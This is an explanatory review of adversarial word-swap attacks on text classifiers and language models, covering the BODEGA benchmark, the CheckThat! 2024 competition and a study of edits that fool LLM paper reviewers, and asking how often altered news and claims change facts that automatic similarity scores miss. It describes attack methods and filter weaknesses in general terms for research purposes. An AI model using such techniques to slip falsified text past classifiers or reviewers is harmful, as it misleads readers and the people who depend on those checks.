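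Hauser and colleagues think the TFAdjusted minimums are too strict because they reject many swaps that people accept. They tried a milder change, which corrects the drift in TextFooler's similarity check by always comparing the new text with the original. With the other settings unchanged, the attack's success rate on AG News fell from 84.99% to 24.95%. Raising the minimums to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences reduced it to 7.51%. These figures are useful for short news items, but nobody has rated the altered texts that pass these checks, so the share that preserves the meaning is unknown.

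### Degrees of suspicion

In a 2025 study of graded suspicion, Tonni and colleagues used a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. People rated film-review sentences from 1, "very confident" that a human wrote the text without computer alteration, to 5, "very confident" that a computer altered it. The average was 2.05 for original sentences and 2.42 for altered ones, so people leaned towards "human" for both.

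| Text | Average suspicion (1–5) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| A misspelling attack | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The share of altered sentences that people suspected depends on which ratings count as suspicion. It is 27% if only a 4 or 5 counts, and 71% if anything above 1 does. Tonni and colleagues note that the 71% is closer to the 60.33% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But with the same cut-off, people also suspected 61% of the original sentences, compared with 21.43% in that survey. The gap between altered and original sentences is only 10 points with either cut-off, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found a gap of 39 points.

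The instructions may explain some of this. In a smaller test, Tonni and colleagues told people, correctly, that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The overall average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the originals still received the lowest ratings. People also disagreed a good deal. Of the 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 received the same score from all three.

The researchers trained a program to predict these ratings and used it as an extra filter in TextFooler. They tested it on 23 sentences for which it predicted an improvement. In 18 of the 23 pairs, most judges picked the filtered version as the human-written one. The result is promising, but the sample was very small and favoured the filter.

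### How close is the new text to the old one?

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people both versions of a text with the changed words in colour. People rated each pair from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). TextFooler's edits averaged 2.94 on film reviews and 2.82 on customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. Only 17% of the film-review pairs and 10% of the Trustpilot pairs received a 1.

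This study is especially relevant to news because it analyzes changed names separately. In one altered Trustpilot review, cables imported "from the us and china" became yarn imported "from the us and porcelain". The 100 texts with a changed name averaged 3.12, worse than the 598 with a wrong word form (2.84) or the 22 with a foreign word (2.78). Of the three, only changed names had a statistically significant effect. The effect was small, though, and all three together explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. A wrong name can ruin a news report even if it changes the average rating by only a few tenths of a point.

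The researchers then added filters against all three kinds of change and reran the attack on the 449 texts with the worst ratings. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the average for the whole Trustpilot set improved from 2.82 to 2.54. This improvement probably overstates the filters' benefit. Ratings are noisy, so texts chosen for their bad scores tend to score better when rated again, even if unchanged. The researchers also kept the old version wherever the new one had not scored better, so the average could only improve.

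Five of these studies asked people to compare TextFooler's texts with the originals. The table converts their results to a common scale, where 0 is the worst possible answer and 1 the best.

| Study | What people judged | Converted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues (MR) | Whether the sentences are similar | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues (MR) | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 0.59 |
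| Tonni and colleagues (film reviews) | How close the two texts are | 0.52 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether the new text preserves the meaning | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap preserves the meaning | 0.41 |

The texts, scales and judges differ, so small differences between the scores mean little. But the study of closeness complicates the explanation based on wording, because "close" means nearly the same as "similar", yet its score is much nearer to those for meaning than to the 0.91. People in that study saw the changed words in colour, as did people in the studies by Morris and colleagues and by Hauser and colleagues. Drawing attention to the changes may therefore affect the scores as much as the question's wording does.

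### Why results from reviews may not carry over to news

Almost all of these judgements concern reviews. Hauser and colleagues included AG News, but they report its ratings combined with those for Yelp reviews. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) is an exception because it includes a question on whether an altered news title preserves the original's meaning.

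Bad word swaps do less damage in reviews than in news. A reviewer usually gives an opinion several times, so one bad swap can leave the overall sentiment intact, as when "dullest" became "neatest". A news item may give the number of injured or the name of a company only once, so readers can't correct an error from the rest of the text. Reviews are also informal, so odd wording stands out less. Mozes and colleagues expect that suitable replacements could be even harder to find in journalism, and Dyrmishi and colleagues call for tests on more formal texts.

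The classifiers are also old, as most of the altered texts came from attacks on BERT, its close relatives or earlier networks. Ratings could be even lower for attacks on newer models, if those models are fooled less often by harmless synonyms.

Results are worse for factual claims than for reviews. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check in which only 7% of one attack's altered claims preserved the original meaning.

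## Which facts do attacks on news and claims change, and how often?

That manual check was part of a 2024 competition in attacking credibility classifiers. The organisers built it on BODEGA, the benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues. Both projects ran attacks on news and factual claims, then had people read some of the altered texts.

### Four tasks and one score

In each BODEGA task, a classifier separates credible from non-credible texts. The average lengths in the table come from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, which uses nearly the same data.

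| Task | What the classifier reads | What counts as non-credible | Test texts | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | An article from an outlet that journalists rated as strongly partisan | 400 | 314 words |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | A sentence with a propaganda technique, such as flag-waving | 416 | 22 words |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | A claim that the evidence refutes | 405 | 47 words |
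| Rumours | A Twitter post and the replies to it | A thread that starts from an unreliable source | 415 | 146 words |

Only the fact-checking labels depend on whether a statement is true.

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on each task: BAE, BERT-Attack, TextFooler, PWWS, the genetic attack, DeepWordBug, SememePSO (which replaces words using a search modelled on a swarm) and SCPN (which paraphrases the whole text). The four victims were BERT, a small neural network called a BiLSTM, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They tested each attack on each victim under two rules, for a total of 256 experiments across all tasks. The first rule counted any change in the victim's answer as a success, while the second required the attack to get non-credible text accepted after the victim had correctly caught it.

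The score for one altered text is a product of three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

- Confusion is 1 if the victim's answer changed and 0 if it did not.
- The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, with 1 for identical text. For longer texts, the program pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart and averages the ratings.
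- The character score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

An attack's overall score is its average over all test texts, with each failed attempt counting as 0. The table compares two of the attacks, with results averaged over the four victims. Any change in a victim's answer counted as a success. The semantic and character scores cover successful attempts only.

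| Task | Attack | Answers changed | Semantic | Character | BODEGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Hyperpartisan news | DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Propaganda | DeepWordBug | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
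| Fact checking | DeepWordBug | 31% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Rumours | DeepWordBug | 19% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

DeepWordBug's misspellings kept the texts closer to the originals than BERT-Attack's changes did in every task, but they fooled the victim models much less often. The overall score counts failed attacks as zero, so BERT-Attack scores about twice as high even though it does more damage to each text it alters.

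The character score also penalizes paraphrases, since even a perfect paraphrase in new words would score low. SCPN changed the victim models' answers on 82% of the news articles, but its overall score there was 0.00 and its character score was 0.02. Its semantic score was only 0.09, so these were probably bad paraphrases anyway.

Newer victim models were not always harder to attack. When the goal was to make the model accept refuted claims, the best attack score was 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma.

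### A false date can score almost 1

One of the fact-checking texts says that "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film". BERT-Attack changed the year in this claim to 1987, and the BiLSTM changed its answer. The claim has 48 characters, of which one is different, so on its own it would have a character score of

1 − 1/48 ≈ 0.98

The program compares the whole text, including the Wikipedia evidence, which brings the length to about 260 characters:

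1 − 1/260 ≈ 0.996

Replacing "film" with "movie" would leave the claim true, but it takes five character edits. The character score would be 1 − 5/261, or about 0.98, which is slightly lower than the score for the false date.

The year in the evidence is still 1986, so the edit turned a supported claim into a refuted one. If the BiLSTM had accepted the original claim, rejecting the new one was correct, yet it raised the attack's score. The semantic score can't have been low enough to offset this increase, because the text had one of the 20 highest total scores in its task.

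### The 20 best texts in each task

Przybyła and colleagues found this example when they read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of the four tasks. All 80 came from BERT-Attack's runs against the BiLSTM, so they are the best cases of a strong attack on a weak victim. BERT-Attack changed the BiLSTM's answer on roughly 330 to 390 texts per task, so the 20 they read are the top 5–6% of its successes.

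| Change from the original | News | Propaganda | Claims | Rumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation or a typo | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change in a few minor sentences only | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The researchers count only large changes as failures, so 66 of the 80 texts (82.5%) pass. They take this result as confirmation of the high scores. The evidence is weak for claims and rumours, because a quarter of the best claims and 40% of the best rumours no longer meant the same as the originals.

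The news column looks much better, with one large change in 20, but that figure depends on the row for minor sentences. One article in that row reports that the Syrian army had retaken "the entirety of east Aleppo". The attack changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo". The researchers count this as a success because the other sentences still convey the article's message that the government had won the city.

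That is reasonable for a task about partisan style, because an article celebrating a government victory is just as partisan if it names the wrong district. But the edit doesn't preserve the facts, because the report now misstates which part of the city the army said it had retaken.

The 13 texts in that row may not all contain a false statement, since the category also covers typos and bad grammar in minor sentences. If the six synonymous texts kept all their facts, the published counts show only that between 1 and 14 of the 20 best news articles contain an altered fact.

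### Why articles hide errors that claims do not

A claim usually makes a single statement, so changing one word can make the whole claim false. Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, give the example "The capital city of Turkiye is Ankara", which becomes false if Ankara is replaced with any other city.

An article repeats its main point, which protects the message but not the details. The Aleppo report has about 440 words, and its headline and opening sentences state several times, in different ways, that the government now holds the city. But the opening passage names the eastern part of the city only once, so a reader who sees only the altered version, which says "south", has little reason to suspect an error.

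Averaging also reduces the effect of a single false word on the semantic score, especially in long articles. Suppose, for illustration, that BLEURT gives the altered sentence 0.6 and every unchanged sentence 1. A 20-sentence article would then score (19 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98. A propaganda example is a single sentence, so it would score 0.6. In fact checking, the program treats the claim and the evidence as two parts, so the score would be 0.8.

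BERT-Attack's actual average on news is 0.63, much lower than 0.98, probably because the attack usually has to change words in many sentences. A character score of 0.97 on an article of about 2,000 characters means roughly 60 character edits. An article with only one or two altered words tends to score near the top of the scale, whether those words are adjectives or place names.

How much a text repeats itself seems to matter more than its length. Rumour threads are about three times as long as the fact-checking texts, but they had the most large changes. Przybyła and colleagues point out that the replies in a thread don't repeat the original post and often drift away from its subject. If an attack changes the post, no later sentence restores the meaning.

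In 20 texts per task, the attacks made one large change in news, eight in rumours and five in claims. Even with so few texts, the difference between news and rumours is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between news and claims could be.

### News items with the wrong day

Short news items have little room for repetition. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) print several altered items from AG News. They compare their attack, GAversary, with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that uses counter-fitted embeddings. GAversary runs a genetic search. It replaces a word by hiding it, finding others that fit the four words on either side, and choosing the one that moves the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer.

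GAversary reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 73.2%, while BAE reduced it to 81.6% and A2T to 82.9%. GAversary changed 12.3% of the words, about five in an average item.

One news item reports that the US Congress passed a space tourism bill and that the Senate voted on Wednesday. A2T changed the day to Thursday. GAversary kept the day but changed the headline from "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill". Singh and colleagues call the A2T edit a factual change and the GAversary edit subtle. The new headline is literally true, since the Senate did pass the bill, but a reader could think that the House still had to vote.

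Another item describes the mood in Greece after the "success of Games", apparently the Olympics. GAversary changes "Games" to "Gaming", which suggests the gaming industry instead. BAE and A2T both change the phrase to the nearly meaningless "success of time".

Singh and colleagues report that all three attacks replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, for example changing "Melbourne" to other Australian cities and the initials "T N" to other initials. They attribute this to the embeddings, which place such names close together. They don't count how often it happened.

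### What human judges found in the competition

The InCrediblAE competition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), shows how often attacks change facts, at least in claims. Six teams attacked classifiers in BODEGA's four tasks and a new one on COVID-19 misinformation. Each task had three victim classifiers: a BiLSTM, BERT, and a RoBERTa model adversarially trained on texts altered by BERT-Attack. The main ranking averaged the BODEGA scores from all 15 combinations of task and classifier.

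For each team, the organisers then randomly drew 100 altered claims that had fooled the RoBERTa classifier. They chose fact checking because small edits there can easily change the correct label. One participant and one organiser judged each pair of texts, with the differences highlighted, and a third person settled disagreements. The judges decided whether the new text preserved the meaning, changed it, or made no sense.

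The judges' instructions give changed years, names and places as examples of a changed meaning, so the judgements come closer to measuring fact preservation than the ratings of film reviews did. But they are not very consistent. The first two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The next table lists the teams by automatic ranking. The last three columns cover claims altered to attack RoBERTa, the only combination of text type and model that people judged.

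| Team | Main edits | Average BODEGA score, all 15 tests | Answers changed | Semantic score | Judged to preserve the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFact | Replaced words | 0.75 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Replaced or deleted words | 0.71 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 0.48 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
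| MMU_NLP | Look-alike letters, replaced words | 0.38 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.35 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |

Human judges ranked the teams in almost the reverse order of the automatic BODEGA score, placing its top two teams last and its bottom two first.

The rankings reverse partly because the BODEGA score penalises failed attacks, while the judges saw only successful ones. Multiplying the share of answers changed by the share of texts that preserved the meaning gives the approximate share of all attempts that fooled the classifier and kept the meaning, a measure much like the adjusted potency of Thorne and Vlachos. It is 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 50% for SINAI, compared with 14% for Palöri, 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners. SINAI loses its first place, but the winners of the automatic ranking are still at the bottom.

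The semantic score does not match the judges' decisions for these two teams either. TextTrojaners scored 0.84 and MMU_NLP 0.78, although the judges accepted 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

The changes depend on the type of edit. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes the winner of the automatic evaluation, which combines several attacks. The organisers read its altered claims and noticed changes to key information such as times and places. TextTrojaners used BeamAttack, which takes replacements from a masked language model and can delete words. The judges found that 63% of its texts changed the meaning and 30% made no sense. In one, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

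SINAI replaced letters with look-alikes, so a reader still sees the same names and numbers. Demirok and colleagues, who entered as TurQUaz, started from the same idea. In a claim about Ankara, they made the city's name unreadable to the classifier but left it readable to people, since naming another city would make the claim false. They also split words with a space, and the organisers think this explains their lower result, because a split word can change meaning or lose it.

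Look-alike letters are faithful edits, but they are easy to undo with the kind of table that Shill and Nandi used. The competition's victim models apparently had no such table. The extra training also gave some protection, as SINAI changed the answer on 97% of claims against ordinary BERT but only 50% against RoBERTa.

The results for word replacement are much worse than in BODEGA's manual analysis, where 15 of the 20 best claims passed. The competition used random samples instead of the highest scorers, and its judges had explicit instructions about names and dates. The tougher classifier is probably not the main reason, because BERT-Attack, which the organisers ran for comparison, changed RoBERTa's answer on 79% of claims and BERT's on 77%.

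Nobody judged the competition's news articles, where OpenFact and TextTrojaners had some of their best scores (0.89 and 0.91 against the BiLSTM). The BeamAttack paper reports that its method changed 4.8% of the words in successful attacks on articles, or about 15 words in an article of average length. Most articles contain many names, dates and figures, so the changed words probably often include at least one of them.

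### The kinds of fact that changed

The table sorts the published examples by the kind of fact affected. It shows which errors occur but not how common each kind is, because the judges in BODEGA and the competition recorded how much the meaning had changed, not which fact was wrong.

| Kind of fact | Original | Altered | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | A 1986 film | A 1987 film | BERT-Attack |
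| Day | Passed Wednesday | Passed Thursday | A2T |
| Place | East Aleppo | South Aleppo | BERT-Attack |
| Institution | Congress passes a bill | The Senate passes a bill | GAversary |
| Event | Success of the Games | Success of gaming | GAversary |
| What a figure counts | 70,000 homes | 70,000 houses | BERT-Attack |
| What people did | Drew cartoons | Contributed cartoons | BERT-Attack |

In the sentence about homes, Puerto Rico's housing secretary estimates the damage from a hurricane. Przybyła and colleagues class the edit as synonymous, and most readers would probably agree. But a flat is a home and not a house, so the altered sentence attributes a slightly different statistic to the official. The number is unchanged, so a check that compared only the digits would miss the difference.

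Attacks can also introduce subjects the original never mentioned. Across 6,503 successful BeamAttack texts, the attack added the word "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488, "nazis" in 137 and "trump" in 70. The researchers suspect that "facts" made texts look factual to the classifier and "advertisement" made them look commercial. Adding either word may not introduce a false claim, but adding a reference to Nazis can introduce an accusation.

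A grammar check would miss many of these changes. The BeamAttack paper found that every word kept its part of speech in 43.8% of 2,130 texts with a single replaced word. Replacing "Wednesday" with "Thursday" or "1986" with "1987", for example, changes a fact but not the part of speech.

Singh and colleagues suggest using named entity recognition, software that marks the names of people, places and organisations, to stop attacks from replacing those names. This rule, if it also covered numbers and dates, would have protected the year, the day and "Congress". It might have missed the Aleppo error, because the attack changed only the word before the city's name. It would have allowed "houses" and "contributed", which replaced words that aren't names.

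## Can automatic scores detect a changed fact?

A rule that protects names doesn't prevent other changes, such as "homes" becoming "houses", so researchers usually also compute a score for the altered text. Most of these scores measure its similarity to the original, which stays high when only one word is false.

### Counting characters and words

Edit distance counts the characters that differ, and word overlap counts the words that both texts share. BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, also counts shared sequences of up to four words. None of these counts depends on what the words mean. The table compares four versions of the invented sentence "The company said the smoke was not toxic".

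| New version | Words inserted, deleted or replaced | New version's words found in the original | Same claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company said the smoke was toxic | 1 | 7 of 7 | No |
| The company said the smoke was now toxic | 1 | 7 of 8 | No |
| The firm stated that the smoke was not poisonous | 4 | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| The smoke was not toxic, the company said | 6 | 8 of 8 | Yes |

The two false versions need the fewest edits, and both share more words with the original than the faithful paraphrase does.

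*Elephant in the Room* found a similar problem with real attacks. Short Yelp reviews altered by a word-swapping version of HotFlip scored 80.0 out of 100 on BLEU, although people called about four in five of them bad paraphrases. Sentence embeddings matched people's judgments better. The average similarity was 38.1 for HotFlip's texts and 84.1 for TextFooler's, which people also much preferred.

### Why one word barely moves an embedding

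If a sentence encoder gives the original text the embedding u and the edited version the embedding v, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Developers test encoders on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. According to Morris and colleagues, the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with those ratings, and the scores of a BERT version trained for the task have a correlation of 0.865. The pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, so an encoder can rank most of them correctly without distinguishing "14 workers" from "40 workers".

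Long texts make the problem worse. The next table shows the average similarity that Jin and colleagues measured after TextFooler attacked BERT.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Words changed | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 215 | 6.1% | 0.86 |
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 11.7% | 0.76 |
| Yelp | 152 | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| MR | 20 | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| AG News | 43 | 22.0% | 0.57 |

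The score falls by roughly 0.02 for every 1% of words changed. At that rate, one wrong word would lower the score of a 43-word news item by about 0.05 and that of an 885-word article by about 0.002. This is a rough extrapolation from heavily edited texts, but a drop of 0.002 is far too small for any practical minimum score to catch. A false date may lower the score even less than an unusual synonym does, because two dates, two numbers, two names or two opposites tend to have similar embeddings.

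Raising the minimum doesn't solve this. Suppose a faithful edit scores 0.95 and a false one scores 0.99. Any minimum that accepts the first also accepts the second. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, make this argument about chatbots that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. They also explain why a cleverer formula for comparing embeddings may not help:

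I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

Here Y is whether the stored answer is correct for the new question, X is the full text, and Z is the pair of embeddings. I(Y; X) is how much information the text contains about Y, and the last term is how much of that information the embeddings have lost. If the last term is above zero, no calculation on the embeddings alone can recover the lost information, so a program has to use the text itself.

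Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often a rewording changes the meaning even though it passes a high similarity threshold. They reworded questions about a document until a language model stopped answering faithfully. One attack replaced words and kept only versions above a minimum cosine similarity to the original. A separate language model then judged whether the new question had the same meaning.

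| Minimum cosine | Gemma, before the judge | Gemma, after | Llama, before the judge | Llama, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Even at 0.99, the judge rejected three-quarters of the apparent successes against Gemma and four-fifths of those against Llama. The paper gives rejection rates of 60% and 67%, but those figures match rejections as a share of all attempts, not of apparent successes. The exact rates are uncertain because the percentages fit samples of only about 12 to 15 questions, but the judge rejected most apparent successes in every row.

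One printed example is a question about "the total number of shares of common stock" on a certain date. The attack changed this to "the total number per share of common stock", which changes the question and makes little sense. The researchers used a minimum score of 0.99 for this attack, so the pair must have scored at least that.

### What a 15-word window changes

An obvious improvement is to compare only the words near the edit. TextAttack's version of TextFooler does this with a 15-word window. TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* lets a user turn the window off so that the encoder processes the full text.

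One word is 6.7% of a 15-word window but only 0.1% of an 885-word article. At the rate in Jin and colleagues' results, swapping one word would lower the window's score by about 0.13, compared with 0.002 for the whole article. The window makes the filter much more sensitive to each edit, but a false number may still lower the score no more than a harmless synonym does. The filter also can't detect a contradiction between distant parts of an article, such as 14 injured in the headline and 40 in the sixth paragraph.

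Other settings weaken the filter further. Like Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, TextAttack compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original. It allows an angle of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) between the two embeddings, or a cosine of at least 0.88. In the worst case, three swaps in the same window could each pass but together turn the embedding by 1.5 radians, leaving a cosine of 0.07 with the original. Hauser and colleagues found a much lower success rate after correcting this drift, which suggests that it matters in practice.

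The sentence filter also skips any text shorter than its window. The headline about radioactive dust has ten words, so the filter would not run if someone posted it alone. The check on individual word embeddings would still apply, but it might accept "Belarusian" as a replacement for "Ukrainian".

TextFooler protects some facts better with a list of words it never edits. For those words, the list is completely reliable, unlike any similarity minimum. It includes "not", "no", "never", "before", "after", "almost" and "hundred", but not "nearly", "two" or "million". The attack therefore can't change "almost" in "almost 40 people", but it could change "nearly" in "nearly 40 people".

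### BERTScore, BLEURT and the peer-review study

BERTScore compares texts piece by piece. BERT gives every word, or part of a word, an embedding that depends on the surrounding text. The program then pairs each piece with the most similar piece in the other text. Precision is the average similarity for the pieces of the new text, recall is the average for those of the original, and the usual score, F1, combines them:

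F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a sentence has 20 pieces, of which 19 match perfectly and one scores 0.7. The average is (19 + 0.7)/20, or 0.985, whether the mismatched piece is a synonym or an opposite. Swapping who did what to whom may also lower the score only slightly, because every word still has a match in the other text.

BLEURT is a BERT model further trained on human ratings of machine translations. It can learn from those ratings that some small differences matter, but it still gives each sentence pair a single score. In the 2024 competition, one team's claims had a high average BLEURT score, although judges rejected nearly all of them.

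The evidence on BERTScore conflicts. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. They edited the papers to raise the scores the models gave, then measured how much the edited sentences differed from the originals.

| Attack | Characters changed | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 7.6% | 0.9885 |
| BERT-Attack | 13.6% | 0.9828 |
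| DeepWordBug | 0.9% | 0.9816 |
| PuncAttack (adds punctuation inside words) | 0.7% | 0.9749 |
| StyleAdv (rewrites sentences in biblical style) | 131% | 0.8558 |

The researchers conclude that most of the edits are "subtle and semantically faithful". Human judges in other studies were much less convinced, rating TextFooler's texts only about halfway up the scale for preserving meaning, and BERT-Attack's lower.

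The scores are probably high because BERTScore uses only the top of its scale. Unchanged text doesn't explain them, since Lin and colleagues compared only the sentences that had changed. In the same study, two human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.8403, while two reviews of different papers averaged 0.8468. A simple measure of shared words did separate the two groups, at 0.41 and 0.22. If unrelated reviews score about 0.85, then 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, and StyleAdv's 0.8558 is close to the score for unrelated texts. The comparison is only approximate because whole reviews are much longer than single sentences.

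The attacks' ranking by score is also a poor guide to how well they preserve meaning. PuncAttack changed "conjunction" to "c&onjunction", which readers can easily correct, yet its edits scored lower than BERT-Attack's. In its printed example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which means the opposite. The paper doesn't give a separate score for this sentence, but only one of its 20 words differs.

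Lin and colleagues also ran a study with 31 graduate students. When the students saw an original paper beside one altered by BERT-Attack, they picked the altered one 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They found the altered paragraph in only 8% of cases. This is good evidence that the edits are hard to notice, but not that they preserve the meaning.

The results are therefore compatible. BERTScore shows that most words in the altered sentences still have a close match, the students' answers show that the edits are hard to notice, and the human ratings show that readers often doubt whether the meaning is the same. The ratings are the best evidence about meaning, though they come from film and business reviews. Nobody rated the meaning of the edited papers or counted how many of their statements had become false.

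### Fluency and grammar scores

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. If the text has n pieces and the model gives piece i a probability pᵢ based on the pieces before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Perplexity varies so much between kinds of text that a fixed maximum is of little use. With the same attack and victim model, Sharma and colleagues measured an average of 91.6 on one set of questions and 1,153 on another. A checker should instead compare the edited text's perplexity with the original's.

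A classifier trained to recognise acceptable English is not necessarily better. *Elephant in the Room* tried one based on BERT, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. The researchers replaced it with a score based on a language model's sentence probabilities, which agreed well with people's judgements of fluency.

Grammar checkers are good at finding the errors that word swaps introduce. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Morris and colleagues also list mistakes that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 examples, one rule about verb forms found 25 errors in the originals and 328 in the altered versions.

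These tools remove awkward edits but keep fluent ones that make the text false. For example, "closed its plant on 4 March" is as grammatical as "closed its plant on 3 March" and nearly as predictable.

### Entailment and comparison of claims

Entailment comes closer to testing facts. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements mean the same if each entails the other:

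same(A, B) = entails(A, B) and entails(B, A)

Entailment must be checked in both directions because an attack can remove a detail or add one. "A fire injured 14 workers" entails "A fire injured workers", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because it omits the number. If an attack adds a detail, the new sentence entails the original, but the original does not entail the new one.

Entailment is hard to apply to a whole article because the program has to find one wrong detail among hundreds of words. Entailment classifiers can also be attacked. TextFooler changed nearly all of BERT's correct answers on entailment pairs, and TFAdjusted, which has stricter filters, still changed some.

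Comparing claims breaks the judgment into smaller decisions. A program, usually a language model, splits both versions into separate statements, matches them and checks each pair. For the item about Nordal Chemicals, the list might begin as follows.

| Part of the claim | Original | Edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | A fire injured 14 workers | A fire injured 14 workers |
| Cause of the fire | A faulty valve started it | A faulty valve worsened it |
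| Certainty about the cause | Investigators believe it | Investigators believe it |
| State of the smoke | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Source for the smoke | The company | Doctors |

The article passes only if every row matches. Averaging the rows would give this version 60% even though it misreports both the cause and the source. An article with 50 rows and the same two errors would score 96%.

This check can compare only the statements that the program lists. If the program records "doctors said the smoke was not toxic" without the source, the check misses the error. It may also miss a false impression that no single sentence states, as with the headline "Senate Passes Bill". Even Cen and colleagues' check, which handled one short claim at a time, sometimes differed from people's judgments.

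### How well language-model judges agree with people

Sharma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to test entailment in both directions. They also instructed it to reject a question that left out key information, added irrelevant details or changed the correct answer. Two people then applied the same criteria to 150 examples.

The researchers report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

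κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both judges gave "same" and "different" as often as they did, but at random. The published figures for the first person fit these counts:

| | Person: same | Person: different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: same | 66 | 15 |
| Model: different | 9 | 60 |

The model and the first person agreed on 126 of the 150 pairs, or 84%. The model answered "same" 54% of the time and the person 50%, so chance agreement is 0.54 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.50, or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.680. Kappa for the second person was 0.639.

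Simple agreement can mislead when changed facts are rare. If 95% of pairs are unchanged, a judge that always answers "same" is right 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

The two people agreed with each other at 0.634, about as well as the model agreed with each of them. That is a good result for a cheap model. Their score also means that people disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing, which limits what any test of this kind can show.

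The most important cases for checking facts are the pairs that the model accepted but the person rejected. There were 15 of these, or 19% of the 81 pairs the model accepted. For the second person, the share was about 11%. If a news attack counted every accepted text as faithful, a similar share of its successes might actually be unfaithful. News articles could be harder to judge, since these pairs were short questions.

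Some of the printed examples are questionable. One attack changed a question about the "initial suspected cause" of a 2017 earthquake in South Korea to one about the "leading theory". According to the document, one fault was suspected first and the weather agency later named another, so the two questions can have different answers. The judge presumably accepted this pair, because the researchers counted only attacks that passed it. In a crime report, the same edit would turn the first suspect into the main suspect.

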